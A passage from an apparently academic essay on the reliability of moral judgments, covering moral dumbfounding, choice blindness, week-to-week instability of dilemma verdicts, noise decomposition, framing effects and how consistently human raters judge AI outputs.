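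They therefore proposed stricter tests. A person's verdict counts as based on a principle only if she also mentions the principle when explaining the verdict in her own words. If the principle concerns harm, she must also apply it to other cases, by condemning boxing, contact sports and risky activities in general. Participants went through the counterarguments online and then chose one of three answers: that there was nothing wrong with the act, that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. Only people who chose the last answer counted as dumbfounded. The table shows how many of the 502 people in the largest study met each definition.

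| Who is excluded for having a reason | People left | Dumbfounded | Share of those left | Share of all 502 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 502 | 88 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Anyone who agrees with a harm or norm principle (Royzman and colleagues' rule) | 84 | 9 | 10.7% | 1.8% |
| Only those who also state the principle themselves | 294 | 52 | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| As in the row above, but harm counts only if they also apply it elsewhere | 345 | 69 | 20.0% | 13.7% |

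Depending on the counting rule, the same answers yield a dumbfounding rate of 1.8% to 17.5% of the whole sample. Royzman and colleagues' rule gives almost exactly the share they had found, although they reached theirs only after interviewing the four remaining students. McHugh and colleagues consider those interviews unfair. If social pressure can make people look dumbfounded, then pointing out their inconsistencies and inviting them to revise their answers can also make them stop looking dumbfounded. Royzman and colleagues note that one case in 53 is not significantly more than zero, but even one genuine case would show that dumbfounding exists.

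The best evidence against Royzman and colleagues' rule comes from the 125 people who said there was nothing wrong with the siblings' act. Of these, 66 agreed with one of the principles that were supposed to explain why others condemned it. So agreeing with such a principle is not enough to make someone condemn the act, though it may still be the reason for those who do. Two people can both expect a relationship to suffer, but one may think this makes the act wrong while the other thinks adults may take that chance.

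The rule in the last row is too strict about harm, because hardly anybody believes that every activity that could harm someone is wrong. A person can consistently think that siblings should not risk their relationship for one night's fun and that boxers may risk a broken nose. In a smaller study with 111 people, only one person stated the harm principle, agreed with it and applied it in every case. McHugh and colleagues conclude that a general harm principle is unlikely to guide moral judgment. They allow that people may hold narrower principles about harm, but their questions could not detect them. The rule in the third row is more reasonable, though it still misses people who have several reasons and write down only one.

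Moving the questions online did not remove the pressure on participants. They had no interviewer to please, but they were asked how the siblings' behavior could be wrong in a question that included the statement that it "did not harm anyone". A participant who did not believe the statement could easily have concluded that harm was not an acceptable answer.

### "It's just wrong"

The count also depends on whether a declaration such as "incest is wrong" is a reason. The original study treated such declarations as a sign of dumbfounding. Royzman and colleagues treat them as statements of a principle, and found that students who made them were more likely to say that breaking a moral norm is wrong even if nobody is harmed. McHugh and colleagues did not count them as dumbfounding in 2020, but think this makes their estimates too low, since stating an intuition is not the same as giving a reason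 for it. Counting them would have added 50 people to the 88 in the first row of the table, raising the share to 27%.

Every chain of reasons has to end somewhere. Someone who condemns an act because it causes pain might have no answer if an interviewer asked what is wrong with causing pain, but few psychologists would call her dumbfounded. It seems unfair to accept "it hurts people" as a complete answer and reject "it's incest" without a reason to think that only harm can be basic. However, when Royzman and colleagues asked the students who considered norm violations inherently wrong to explain why, about 71% mentioned bad consequences in general. So people may condemn the siblings because of a rule, and support the rule because of what would usually happen without it. Pointing out that nothing bad happened this time does not refute that position.

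The sibling story probably dumbfounds some people, but far fewer than the original interviews suggested. Researchers cannot tell from the table whether the true share is closer to 2% or 15%, because the answers do not show which reasons people actually relied on.

### Other countries and other stories

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States and from English-speaking or northern European participants, so the effect could depend on Western ideas about what makes an act wrong. In 2023, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues reported evidence of dumbfounding in samples from China, India, and North Africa and the Middle East. According to Butterfill's summary of their results, the story that dumbfounded people most often was the cannibal story in China and Footbridge in the other two samples, whereas in Western samples it is usually the sibling story.

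The result for Footbridge is surprising because pushing a man to his death is not a harmless taboo. Participants who refused to push him were told that pushing would save more lives, could not answer this, and admitted that they could not give a reason. Royzman and colleagues' main objection, that participants do not believe the story is harmless, cannot apply here. But these participants had an obvious reason available, that pushing the man kills him. They could not explain why this matters more than the five deaths it would prevent, which moral philosophers also find hard to explain. A count of people who have no reason for their verdict will therefore be higher if it includes people who have a reason but cannot defend it.

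### Defending an answer one never gave

While the dispute over Julie and Mark is about whether people have reasons, another experiment tested whether the reasons people give can be the ones behind their answers. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in Sweden to mark how far they agreed with 12 statements about moral principles or current moral issues. The survey was on a clipboard, and when participants turned the page, a hidden patch of glue pulled off some of the statements and uncovered others underneath. Two of the new statements meant the opposite of the originals. A participant who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted to.

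The experimenters then asked participants to read some of the statements aloud and explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent of participants failed to notice at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of what they had marked on at least one statement. Choice blindness is the failure to notice that one's recorded choice has been swapped, and people who show it often defend the swapped choice.

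Participants had no reason to expect a sheet of paper to change, and some may have assumed that they had misread the statement the first time. Others may have had no firm opinion. Many people value both privacy and security, so they could sincerely defend either side. Even so, the reasons they gave for the reversed answer cannot explain why they had marked the original one. Unlike the students in Virginia, these participants had no trouble finding reasons, and an interviewer who heard only their explanations would have had no sign that the answers had been reversed.

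This supports part of Haidt's theory better than the sibling story does, because it shows that people can make up reasons for a moral answer after the fact and believe those reasons are their own. It does not show that they usually do so, or that reasons played no part in the original answers. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's first experiment, philosophers also seemed to choose principles to fit their verdicts, but that effect did not replicate.

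### What a stated reason can show

A verdict that somebody cannot defend may still be correct. Native speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing the rule it breaks, and a person might recognize a wrong in the same way, from experience that she can't put into words. An interview that exhausts her reasons does not settle whether her moral intuitions deserve this kind of trust. A fluent explanation also does not show that a verdict is sound, or even that it is the verdict she actually gave. Asking raters of AI text to explain their choices would therefore be a poor way to find out which choices to trust.

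A better way to test a stated reason is to change the fact it mentions and see whether the verdict changes. Kneer and Skoczeń did this when they told some participants how likely the flood had been, and Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong came close when they drew attention to the risks of incest. Someone who says that Julie and Mark were wrong to risk their relationship should be less troubled by incest between siblings who had already broken off all contact. If she condemns both pairs equally, her verdict probably did not depend on the risk to the relationship, unless she has another reason that applies to both.

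## How often people change their verdict on the same case

People often give a different verdict when they judge an identical case again a week later. Changing a fact in a case and asking again is therefore a good test of a stated reason only if the verdict would have stayed the same without the change.

### The same dilemmas a week later

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning "neither". Six to eight days later they judged the same dilemmas in the same order. Only the characters' names were different, which made the stories harder to recognize. After another six to eight days, 241 of the participants judged the dilemmas a third time.

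| Measure | First to second round | Second to third round |
|---|---|---|
| Retest correlation | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Gave a different rating | 49% | 43% |
| Crossed from one side of the midpoint to the other | 14% | 12% |
| Moved onto or off the midpoint | 11% | 9% |

The retest correlation is 1 if the first ratings predict the second ones perfectly, and 0 if they don't help predict them. By convention, researchers who design psychological tests often treat 0.70 as adequate. The share of people who crossed the midpoint is easier to interpret. About one verdict in seven switched between "should" and "should not" within a week. A reversal can be as small as two points, from 3 to 5, but the average was 3.6 points, so most of these people were not just making small moves around "neither".

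The reversals came from many participants, not just a few erratic ones. Between the first two rounds, 46% of people reversed none of their six verdicts, 33% reversed one and 21% reversed more than one. If every verdict had the same 14% chance of being reversed, about 40% of people would have reversed none, close to the observed 46%.

People reversed their verdicts more often on some dilemmas than on others. Only 8% reversed their verdict on a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient for his organs, and 10% did so on Footbridge, compared with 20% on a bystander who could divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one. The gas case closely resembles Switch, where verdicts also depended more on the order of the cases than they did in Footbridge.

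These figures suggest that noise could account for much of the 62% inconsistency in the wording experiment in *Fallible but improvable*, since 49% of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's ratings changed when the case was the same. But the two experiments used different scales and intervals, so we can't subtract one figure from the other.

### Whether people had reasons to change

Participants might have changed their minds for good reasons, after thinking about the dilemmas during the week or discussing them with friends. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of this. A change based on a reason should usually last, but verdicts that had reversed between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing again before the third. If reflection caused the changes, reflective and open-minded people should also have changed their verdicts more often, but scores on three tests of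 these traits predicted the changes weakly or not at all.

The researchers also asked participants whether thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and 16% said it had. These people made 19% of the reversals, hardly more than their share of the sample, and some of them had not changed any rating. People are poor at reporting why they changed an answer, so this test is weak, but its result agrees with those of the other two.

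Growing confidence does not explain the changes either. It might move someone's rating from 5 to 7, but not from 5 to 2. Among people whose rating changed but stayed on the same side of the midpoint, only 45% moved toward the extreme, about what we would expect by chance.

The difficulty of the dilemmas may not explain why people change their verdicts. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that their correlations for the dilemmas were similar to those from earlier studies of other moral judgments, including agreement with general moral statements. This comparison is loose, because the earlier studies used different scales and sometimes longer intervals. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, had expected verdicts on the dilemmas to be less stable than answers to two moral questionnaires, but he found them similarly stable on three measures.

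Measurement error is a possible explanation that the study could not test. Participants may have misread a story, clicked the wrong number or not taken the task seriously, while their real verdict stayed the same. Even then, the result would be a problem for researchers who use a single dilemma to classify people as utilitarians, since about one person in seven would be classified differently a week later.

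### Who should get the kidney

A study of a different moral choice allows better tests of both difficulty and measurement error. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Their main experiment had 52 participants who completed at least five of ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 choices, and six pairs of patients came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions on the screen and the order of the facts about them to make the repeats harder to notice.

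Three of the repeated pairs were easy. In one, the first patient would gain 20 years of life from the transplant, had two elderly dependents and had waited 5 years, while the second would gain 5 years of life, had no dependents and had waited 3 years. In the controversial pairs, each patient had important advantages. For example, one might gain more years of life while the other had waited longer.

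The researchers counted how often people departed from their own usual choice on each pair. The rate was 1% or less in the easy cases and 12% to 14% in the controversial ones. Choices were more stable in a smaller first experiment with 19 people, where the rate exceeded 10% for only one pair.

These percentages can't be compared directly with the 14% of dilemma verdicts that reversed, because they measure how often people departed from their usual choice, not how often two of their answers differed. Somebody who chooses patient A eight times out of ten departs from her usual choice 20% of the time, but two of her ten answers picked at random differ 36% of the time. The averages and standard deviations for the controversial cases imply that about a fifth of such pairs differed. Verdicts on the kidney were therefore somewhat less stable than those on the dilemmas, perhaps because nobody could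 answer "neither".

Careless clicking explains little of this, since the same people using the same screen almost never slipped on the easy cases. They also had to confirm every choice, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They were not rushing either, since in each controversial case they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, for instance 13.7 seconds against 9.1.

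Difficulty explains more of the instability. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's other answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to years of life, dependents and other factors, and therefore how evenly matched that person found the two patients. Choices were less stable when the patients were more evenly matched (in the controversial cases, the gap between patients had a correlation of 0.43 with stability). This is better evidence than Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's comparison because the same people answered hard and easy questions in the same format.

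People who reverse their choice may not be contradicting themselves. If a person thinks that two patients have equally good claims to a kidney, she can choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without ever having judged that the first should win. The form gave her no way to say that the claims were equal. Boerstler and colleagues reply that the patients themselves are not indifferent to who gets the kidney. This is a good reason not to base a policy on a single answer, but it does not show that the person made an error.

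Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the study with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often when the patients' advantages conflicted. Some participants relied increasingly on the fact they considered most important. They may have been working out what they believed, or getting tired and taking a shortcut. Researchers can't tell which from the choices alone, and only the first would be a reason to prefer the later verdicts.

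### Dividing up the noise

Retests measure how much one person's verdicts on the same case vary. In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat this variation as one of three parts of noise. Suppose Ruth and Omar each rate how wrong a lie and a theft are, from 1 to 7, then rate both again a week later.

| Judge | Lie, week 1 | Lie, week 2 | Theft, week 1 | Theft, week 2 | Average |
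|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Omar | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

- **Level noise** is the difference in severity between judges. Ruth's ratings average one point above the overall average of 4, and Omar's average one point below it.
- **Pattern noise** is the difference in how judges rank the cases. Ruth thinks the lie is worse than the theft (6 against 4 on average), while Omar thinks the theft is worse (4 against 2).
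- **Occasion noise** is variation in the same judge's ratings of the same case. Each rating in the table is one point away from that judge's own average for that act.

Noise is the standard deviation of the ratings around each case's average. Its square is the sum of the squares of these three parts. Here each part is 1, so noise squared is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

To bring in bias, suppose that both acts really deserve a 3. The average rating is 4, so the bias is 1. The usual measure of total error is the mean squared error, which we get by squaring the error of each rating and averaging the results. The eight errors are 2, 4, 2 and 0 for Ruth and 0, −2, 0 and 2 for Omar. Their squares add up to 32, and 32 divided by 8 is 4. This is an instance of a general identity:

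mean squared error = bias² + noise² = 1 + 3 = 4

The identity holds because each error is the bias plus that rating's difference from the average. Squaring this sum gives the bias squared, the difference squared, and twice the product of the two. Differences from an average add up to zero, so the products cancel when we average over all the ratings.

In this example, removing the bias would reduce the mean squared error from 4 to 3, while removing the noise would reduce it to 1. We can also measure noise without knowing the correct rating, because the ratings' distances from their average don't depend on it.

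The identity counts all disagreement as error, which is reasonable for medical diagnoses but less so for moral verdicts. Ruth may care more about honesty than Omar does, and some philosophers think neither of them has to be mistaken. Occasion noise, where Ruth herself gives different verdicts on the same case at different times, is harder to defend.

We can use the retest correlation to estimate occasion noise. If the changes from week to week are random, the correlation equals the share of the variance in ratings of a dilemma that comes from lasting differences between people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's first figure of 0.66 implies that occasion noise makes up about a third of noise squared, with level and pattern noise making up the rest. The true share of occasion noise could be higher if some participants remembered and repeated their earlier answers.

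Boerstler and colleagues compared people's disagreement with themselves and with others more directly. They fitted statistical models to people's choices about who should get a kidney and checked how often the models picked the same patient. Models of the same person in different sessions agreed about 80% of the time, and models of different people agreed 73% of the time. They were surprised that the difference was so small. But each model of a single session had far less data than the models used to compare different people, which covered all of a person's sessions. Even for a simulated person who followed fixed rules, models of different sessions agreed only 89% of the time. The real difference is therefore probably larger than seven points.

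### Disgust, an effect that did not hold up

If new reasons don't explain most of the changes, passing circumstances might. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong mention that a participant could have been tired, drunk or sitting next to a smelly trash can in one round. They did not test these possibilities, but other psychologists had already studied the effect of bad smells. Haidt theorized that moral verdicts often begin as a flash of revulsion, which suggests that disgust from an unrelated source, called incidental disgust, might make people judge more harshly.

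Several well-known experiments seemed to confirm that incidental disgust makes moral judgments harsher, while others found no effect. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 published and unpublished studies. The average effect was d = 0.11, less than a fifth of a point on the seven-point scale used as an example earlier. The effect was strongest when the disgust came from a taste or smell. Correcting for publication bias reduced the average to −0.01.

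Such corrections are uncertain, but the corrected framing effect was still 0.22, whereas the effect of incidental disgust was small even before correction. Disgust at the act itself could still influence verdicts, since the experiments only tested disgust from other sources. But incidental disgust is a poor explanation for why one verdict in seven reverses within a week.

### How often raters of AI outputs agree

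Developers often check the quality of human ratings by having several people judge the same outputs. How much the raters agree depends heavily on the question. Agreement was nearly 80% in *TaP* (2025), where people chose the better of two answers and could call a tie, but 56% in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), where they chose the more persuasive of two arguments.

Two people who flip coins to choose between two arguments will agree half the time, so 56% is barely better than chance. Researchers therefore also report chance-corrected measures such as Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which divide the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. For the persuasive arguments, the result is roughly (56 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 0.12. Three raters who judged 240 items for *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) agreed 64% of the time,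 with a kappa of 0.41. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 for 400 pairs of responses in conversations about dementia care.

Training may help raters agree. In *Play Favorites* (2025), all three members of a specially trained in-house team gave the same score 81% of the time. But they were scoring single outputs, and the scores were very unevenly distributed, so everyone giving the most common score could account for much of this agreement.

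Fewer studies ask the same raters twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of the pairs. The figure was 74% for pairs where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% for those where they had called it "slightly better". This resembles the kidney result that close calls are less stable, although with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance.

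The other 32% were not necessarily reversals, because participants could also say the second time that the answers were about the same. The 68% is also imprecise, because there were only ten participants. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports an even smaller check, in which raters judged how similar two AI responses were and later saw the same pairs in reverse order. They repeated their exact rating of overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases, and of similarity in meaning in 19 of 24. Even a one-point change counted as a failure to repeat the rating, and judging similarity is a different task from choosing the better answer.

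How often raters agree with themselves limits how often they can be expected to agree with each other. If two raters had identical values but each repeated their own choices only 68% of the time, and their inconsistencies were independent, they would also agree with each other only 68% of the time. So a disagreement between two raters doesn't necessarily mean that they have different values. Pooling many ratings removes much of this random variation. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tested people's preferences about advertising in AI answers, the overall results from two random halves of the data were almost the same (a reliability of about 0.97).

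Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings express no preference. They cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people answered the same political questions almost at random when asked again months later. They say that developers can reasonably use the weak preference of a rater who prefers one answer in 75% of contexts, but that a rater with no view also has to choose an answer.

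Removing the most inconsistent raters from a set of harm ratings flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Removing raters at random would also flip some close majorities, so inconsistency may not explain all of these changes. Retesting would also miss raters who consistently answer a different question from the one intended. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and one who always takes it to mean emotionally supportive will both pass a retest and still disagree with each other.

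## How large the instability is overall

Some philosophers have used these experiments to draw a conclusion about moral judgment as a whole. Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Framing Moral Intuitions*, argues against moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in holding some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. Demaree-Cotton sets out his argument roughly like this:

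1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where those intuitions are unreliable, and ought to know this, they are not justified in holding them until they have confirmed them by inference.
2. Where intuitions are subject to framing effects, they are unreliable.
3. Framing effects on moral intuitions occur in a wide range of circumstances.
4. People ought to be aware of these effects.
5. So in those circumstances, people are not justified in holding their moral intuitions without confirming them by inference.

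Sinnott-Armstrong thinks the evidence is broad enough to cast doubt on moral intuitions in general. He does not conclude that the intuitions are false. Someone could still be justified in thinking it wrong to turn the trolley, but she would need an argument for that view.

Demaree-Cotton objects to step 2. She argues that a process can make some errors and still be reliable enough. Our eyes sometimes deceive us, for example, but we are still justified in believing most of what we see. In her view, what matters is how likely it is that the person would have given a contradictory verdict if the presentation of the case alone had changed. Both she and Sinnott-Armstrong count order as part of the presentation, along with wording. Sinnott-Armstrong wrote that the probability of error is large but did not calculate it. In a reply to critics, he suggested that a belief with a 45% chance of being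 wrong is not justified.

### Demaree-Cotton's 20%

Demaree-Cotton estimates the probability by subtracting one group's percentage from the other's. In Haidt and Baron's story about a car sale, participants rated Nick's lie to Kathy three times, with Kathy as a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Of those who started with the stranger, 88% rated the lie to the friend as worse than the lie to the stranger, compared with 66% of those who started with the friend. She infers a 22% chance that the order decided whether a participant rated the lie to the friend as worse.

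She did the same for 30 effects from seven papers. The gaps ranged from 4 to 40 percentage points and averaged 20. About 80% of people would therefore have given the same verdict either way. She is inclined to think this is reliable enough for us to trust moral intuitions until we have a reason not to.

The 20% is mostly an estimate of order effects. Of the 30 results, 26 concern order, and the other four come from replacing "you" with "Jim" or "John", which she doubts is morally irrelevant. None compares "kill" with "save" or "saved" with "die". She left out the disease problem and Petrinovich and O'Neill's experiments because they asked people what to do rather than what was right. The average also excludes 12 comparisons that showed no significant effect. Including their gaps would lower it to about 16 points.

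### What a gap between two groups can show

The gap is only the smallest possible share of people whose verdict depends on the presentation, because people who would switch in opposite directions cancel out. We can also work out the largest possible share. Suppose a share p1 of people approve of an act under one presentation and p2 under the other, and a share *a* would approve under both. Then p1 − *a* would approve only under the first and p2 − *a* only under the second, so the share whose verdict depends on the presentation is

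p1 + p2 − 2*a*

This is smallest when *a* is at its maximum, the smaller of p1 and p2, and the result is then the gap, |p1 − p2|. It is largest when *a* is as small as possible. If p1 and p2 add up to 1 or less, *a* can be zero, and the result is p1 + p2. If they add up to more than 1, a share of at least p1 + p2 − 1 must approve under both, so the result is 2 − p1 − p2.

In the car sale, 12% of people saw no difference between friend and stranger in one order, and 34% saw none in the other. If everyone who would see no difference in the first order would also see none in the second, the verdict depends on the order for 22% of people. If none of them would, the verdict depends on the order for 46%.

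| Judgment | Share who agreed under each presentation | Smallest share who depend on it | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a friend is worse than lying to a stranger | 88% and 66% | 22% | 46% |
| Turning the trolley is acceptable (Lanteri and colleagues) | 94% and 78% | 16% | 28% |
| Turning the trolley is permissible for "you" or "John" | 65% and 90% | 25% | 45% |
| Karl should not turn the train (Wiegmann and colleagues) | 32% and 68% | 36% | 100% |

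The true share is probably closer to the smallest figure. For the last row to reach 100%, about a third of people would have to respond to the order in the opposite way from everyone else. In McCaffery and Baron's tax experiment, hardly anyone did that.

McDonald and colleagues object that Demaree-Cotton's subtraction hides differences between people and between kinds of judgment. A 20-point gap could mean that everybody has a 20% chance of being swayed each time, or that a fifth of people are swayed every time and the rest never are. Demaree-Cotton discusses both possibilities and suspects the truth is somewhere between them. Wyszynski and Diederich (2022), in *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm*, gave the same people many versions of the disease problem and found that the effect of wording varied with their thinking style and attitude to risk. This is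 evidence against everyone being equally susceptible, but it does not show that anyone is immune.

### How much error this implies

Even if we knew the exact share of people whose judgments depend on how a case is presented, we would not know how often people are wrong. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, points out that people can be consistently wrong, so 80% consistency does not mean 80% reliability.

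If a person's verdict depends on an irrelevant difference in presentation, it is wrong under one presentation and right under the other. If both presentations are equally common and 20% of people are affected this way, 10% of all verdicts are wrong for this reason. The other 80% of people might all be right or all be wrong, so the total error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. For framing alone to produce Sinnott-Armstrong's 45% error rate, the verdicts of 90% of people would have to depend on the presentation. Andow notes that framing effects alone can never show that intuitions are wrong more often than right.

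So the framing experiments do not show as much error as Sinnott-Armstrong's own example requires. The McDonald paper, which he co-wrote, makes the better argument that the amount of error we should tolerate depends on what is at stake. Moral mistakes can break up friendships and families, so even a modest error rate might be a reason to check one's intuitions. This seems right, but the case for checking then depends on the particular judgment rather than on a general failure of moral intuition.

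### From effect sizes to shares of people

The pooled effect of positive versus negative wording is d = 0.50 before correction for unpublished studies and 0.22 after it. These figures can be converted to percentages if we assume that attitudes to an act follow a bell curve, that everyone past a certain point on the curve calls the act wrong, and that a change of wording moves everybody by d standard deviations. If people are evenly split on the act, a d of 0.50 means that about 60% call it wrong under one wording and 40% under the other, a shift of 20 points. A d of 0.22 gives a shift of about 9 points.

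The same push changes fewer verdicts when people mostly agree, because fewer of them are close to the dividing line.

| Share who would call the act wrong under a wording midway between the two | Shift if d = 0.50 | Shift if d = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 points | 9 points |
| 80% | 14 points | 6 points |
| 95% | 5 points | 2 points |
| 99% | 1.4 points | 0.6 points |

McDonald and colleagues conclude that moral intuitions are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests, but their averages do not clearly support this. For an evenly split case, their uncorrected average implies the same 20 points that she found, and their corrected average implies less than half of that.

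### Hard cases and clear wrongs

Experimenters often choose dilemmas that divide people, so their results probably exaggerate how unstable moral judgments are in general. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau replied to Sinnott-Armstrong that no change of wording or context would shake his own belief that it is wrong to torture and humiliate a child. No experiment in this debate suggests otherwise.

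Demaree-Cotton expects strong convictions to protect people from framing. She cites a 1998 review by Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, which found that framing effects outside morality shrink or disappear when people have strong attitudes, as they often do about abortion, or are personally involved. The philosophers who told Schwitzgebel and Cushman that they had a stable opinion are evidence against this, unless their opinions were weaker than they claimed.

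Wright's studies found that people's yes-or-no answers change less on cases they feel confident about. Andow thinks there is a simpler explanation for this than confident intuitions being more stable. Even if framing moved strong and weak intuitions by the same amount, weak ones would change sides more often because they need only a small push. The table above shows the same effect, since d is the same in every row within a column. People can therefore give steady verdicts on clear wrongs even if their feelings about them are as easy to move as their feelings about dilemmas.

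Demaree-Cotton also suggests that framing may do less harm if it only makes people condemn acts they would otherwise permit. Most of the order experiments fit this pattern, but the largest also found a small shift towards leniency. Condemning a permissible act can still be a serious mistake, because someone who wrongly refuses to turn the trolley lets five people die.

### Several influences at once

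Laboratory experiments usually vary one influence at a time, but in everyday life the wording, the cases a person heard about earlier and often a known outcome can all affect the same judgment. Suppose three such influences each have an independent 20% chance of deciding the verdict. The chance that none of them does is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so the chance that at least one does is 49%. If each has only a 9% chance, the chance that at least one decides the verdict is 25%.

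The result depends heavily on whether the influences are independent. If the same fifth of people are susceptible to all three, the figure stays at 20%. Influences can also shift judgments in opposite directions, as when sympathetic wording follows a shocking case. If they all shift judgments the same way and their effects add up, three effects of d = 0.22 total d = 0.66, which would move an evenly split case by about 26 points.

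Demaree-Cotton knew of no experiments on how several frames combine. Five years later, McDonald and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether the effects of different kinds of framing add together or multiply.

Two other results suggest that the 20% is low. In *Moral preference reversals*, the ranking of two killings depended on how the researchers asked about them. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) repeated the same dilemmas a week later, with the same wording and order, and about one verdict in seven reversed. This instability comes on top of framing, but the two percentages cannot simply be added, because a random change can either undo or reinforce the effect of a frame.

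### Changes in strength

A count of reversed verdicts leaves out people who keep their verdict but hold it more or less strongly. Andow argues that these changes matter because people have to weigh their intuitions against each other. Suppose John and Jane both think that it is wrong to claim benefits one is not entitled to, and that the state should support people with certain disabilities. If John feels strongly only about the first and Jane only about the second, they will probably favor different benefits systems. If something made John feel as Jane does, his politics could change without either verdict reversing.

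Such an effect could also have lasting consequences. Andow imagines a student who has a weekly class on climate justice right after one on reproductive ethics. If this order weakens her intuitions about future generations during the class, she may dismiss some arguments and choose different topics to write about, and so hold different views years later.

Andow supports his case with mostly large effects, but they do not separate changes in the strength of a judgment from changes in the verdict. One effect (d = 0.49) concerns how much control "you" or "John" had over the outcome, which is not a moral verdict. He also calculates effects of d = 0.74 to 0.95 from the Göttingen experiment on the runaway train. In three of its four affected cases, the average crossed the midpoint. In the fourth, Trap, the average stayed on the side of disapproval (3.24 on a six-point scale after starting with Switch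 and 2.12 after starting with Footbridge), but the share who disapproved rose from 52% to 80%. His argument holds if changes in strength are common, but the experiments he cites do not show how common they are when verdicts stay the same.

As a remedy, he suggests that philosophers rely on which side of a question an intuition favors and ignore how strong it feels. He admits that this may be hard, because people often weigh intuitions without noticing. Ignoring strength would also discard information. Most people are more certain that torture is wrong than that queue-jumping is, and a moral theory should probably take this into account.

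### What counts for or against an act

Some intuitionists accept that verdicts on whole acts are unstable but defend more basic judgments. W. D. Ross, an influential twentieth-century intuitionist, thought it self-evident that certain facts count for or against an act, for instance that having promised to do something is a reason to do it. He did not think it self-evident what a person should do when such reasons conflict. Evidence about Switch and Footbridge would not undermine a view like his if people agree about the reasons and only their weighing of them is unstable.

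Andow (2018), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, asked people whether a bystander's death counts against pushing him, and whether saving five people counts in favor of redirecting the trolley. He varied the order of the cases and whether the person acting was "you" or "Abigail". Dabbagh (2021) reports in *Intuitions about moral relevance* that these changes had little or no effect on the answers.

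Agreement with supposedly self-evident statements was lower than intuitionists would like. In one experiment only 72% agreed that the bystander's death counts against pushing him, and in some others about a third of participants disagreed with such statements. Andow concluded only that the burden of proof now lies with those who think such intuitions are sensitive to framing.

Dabbagh suspected that participants had misread the question. Someone who thinks pushing the man is right overall might reject the statement that his death "counts against" pushing him, because she takes the statement to be about the final verdict. Dabbagh repeated two of the experiments and added versions designed to prevent this reading. Agreement with the statement rose to about 90%, roughly the share who correctly answered a simple logic question about which of three people is the shortest.

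These results suggest that much of the instability arises when people weigh reasons, not when they recognize them. But as the conversion of d into shares shows, where 90% agree, even a real effect changes few people's answers, so steady agreement does not prove that framing has no effect on these intuitions. Agreeing that a death counts against an act also does not settle whether the act is wrong, and it is this second question that people answer differently.

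### Stable but inconsistent intuitions

The philosopher Joshua Knobe thinks the word "instability" is misleading. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (2021), he calls intuitions unstable if answers to exactly the same question vary dramatically between groups of people or with the surroundings, and inconsistent if people answer two equivalent questions differently. By these definitions, the effect of wording a question with "saved" or "die" is an inconsistency, and it may itself be stable, because it appears in many cultures.

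Much of his evidence comes from experiments that failed to replicate. In one study with 57 people, a bitter drink made moral judgments much harsher (d = 1.22), but a replication with 1,137 people found a negligible effect in the opposite direction. Another study found that washing one's hands after a disgusting film clip changed moral judgments (d = −0.85), but its replication found no effect (d = 0.01). Solving puzzles that encourage reflection did not significantly change judgments of moral dilemmas in a replication with 729 people. By contrast, a replication project reproduced the results of 90% of the philosophical experiments that had changed the text of a case.

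Knobe also discusses an order effect that failed to replicate. Participants read about a man who, without knowing it, has a brain implant that gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. They then said whether he knows the temperature. Early research suggested that their answers depended on which case they had read before. Three replications and a further study with 1,626 people found no such effect. But this question is about knowledge, so these results do not refute the order effect on Switch that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found among nearly 1,400 academics.

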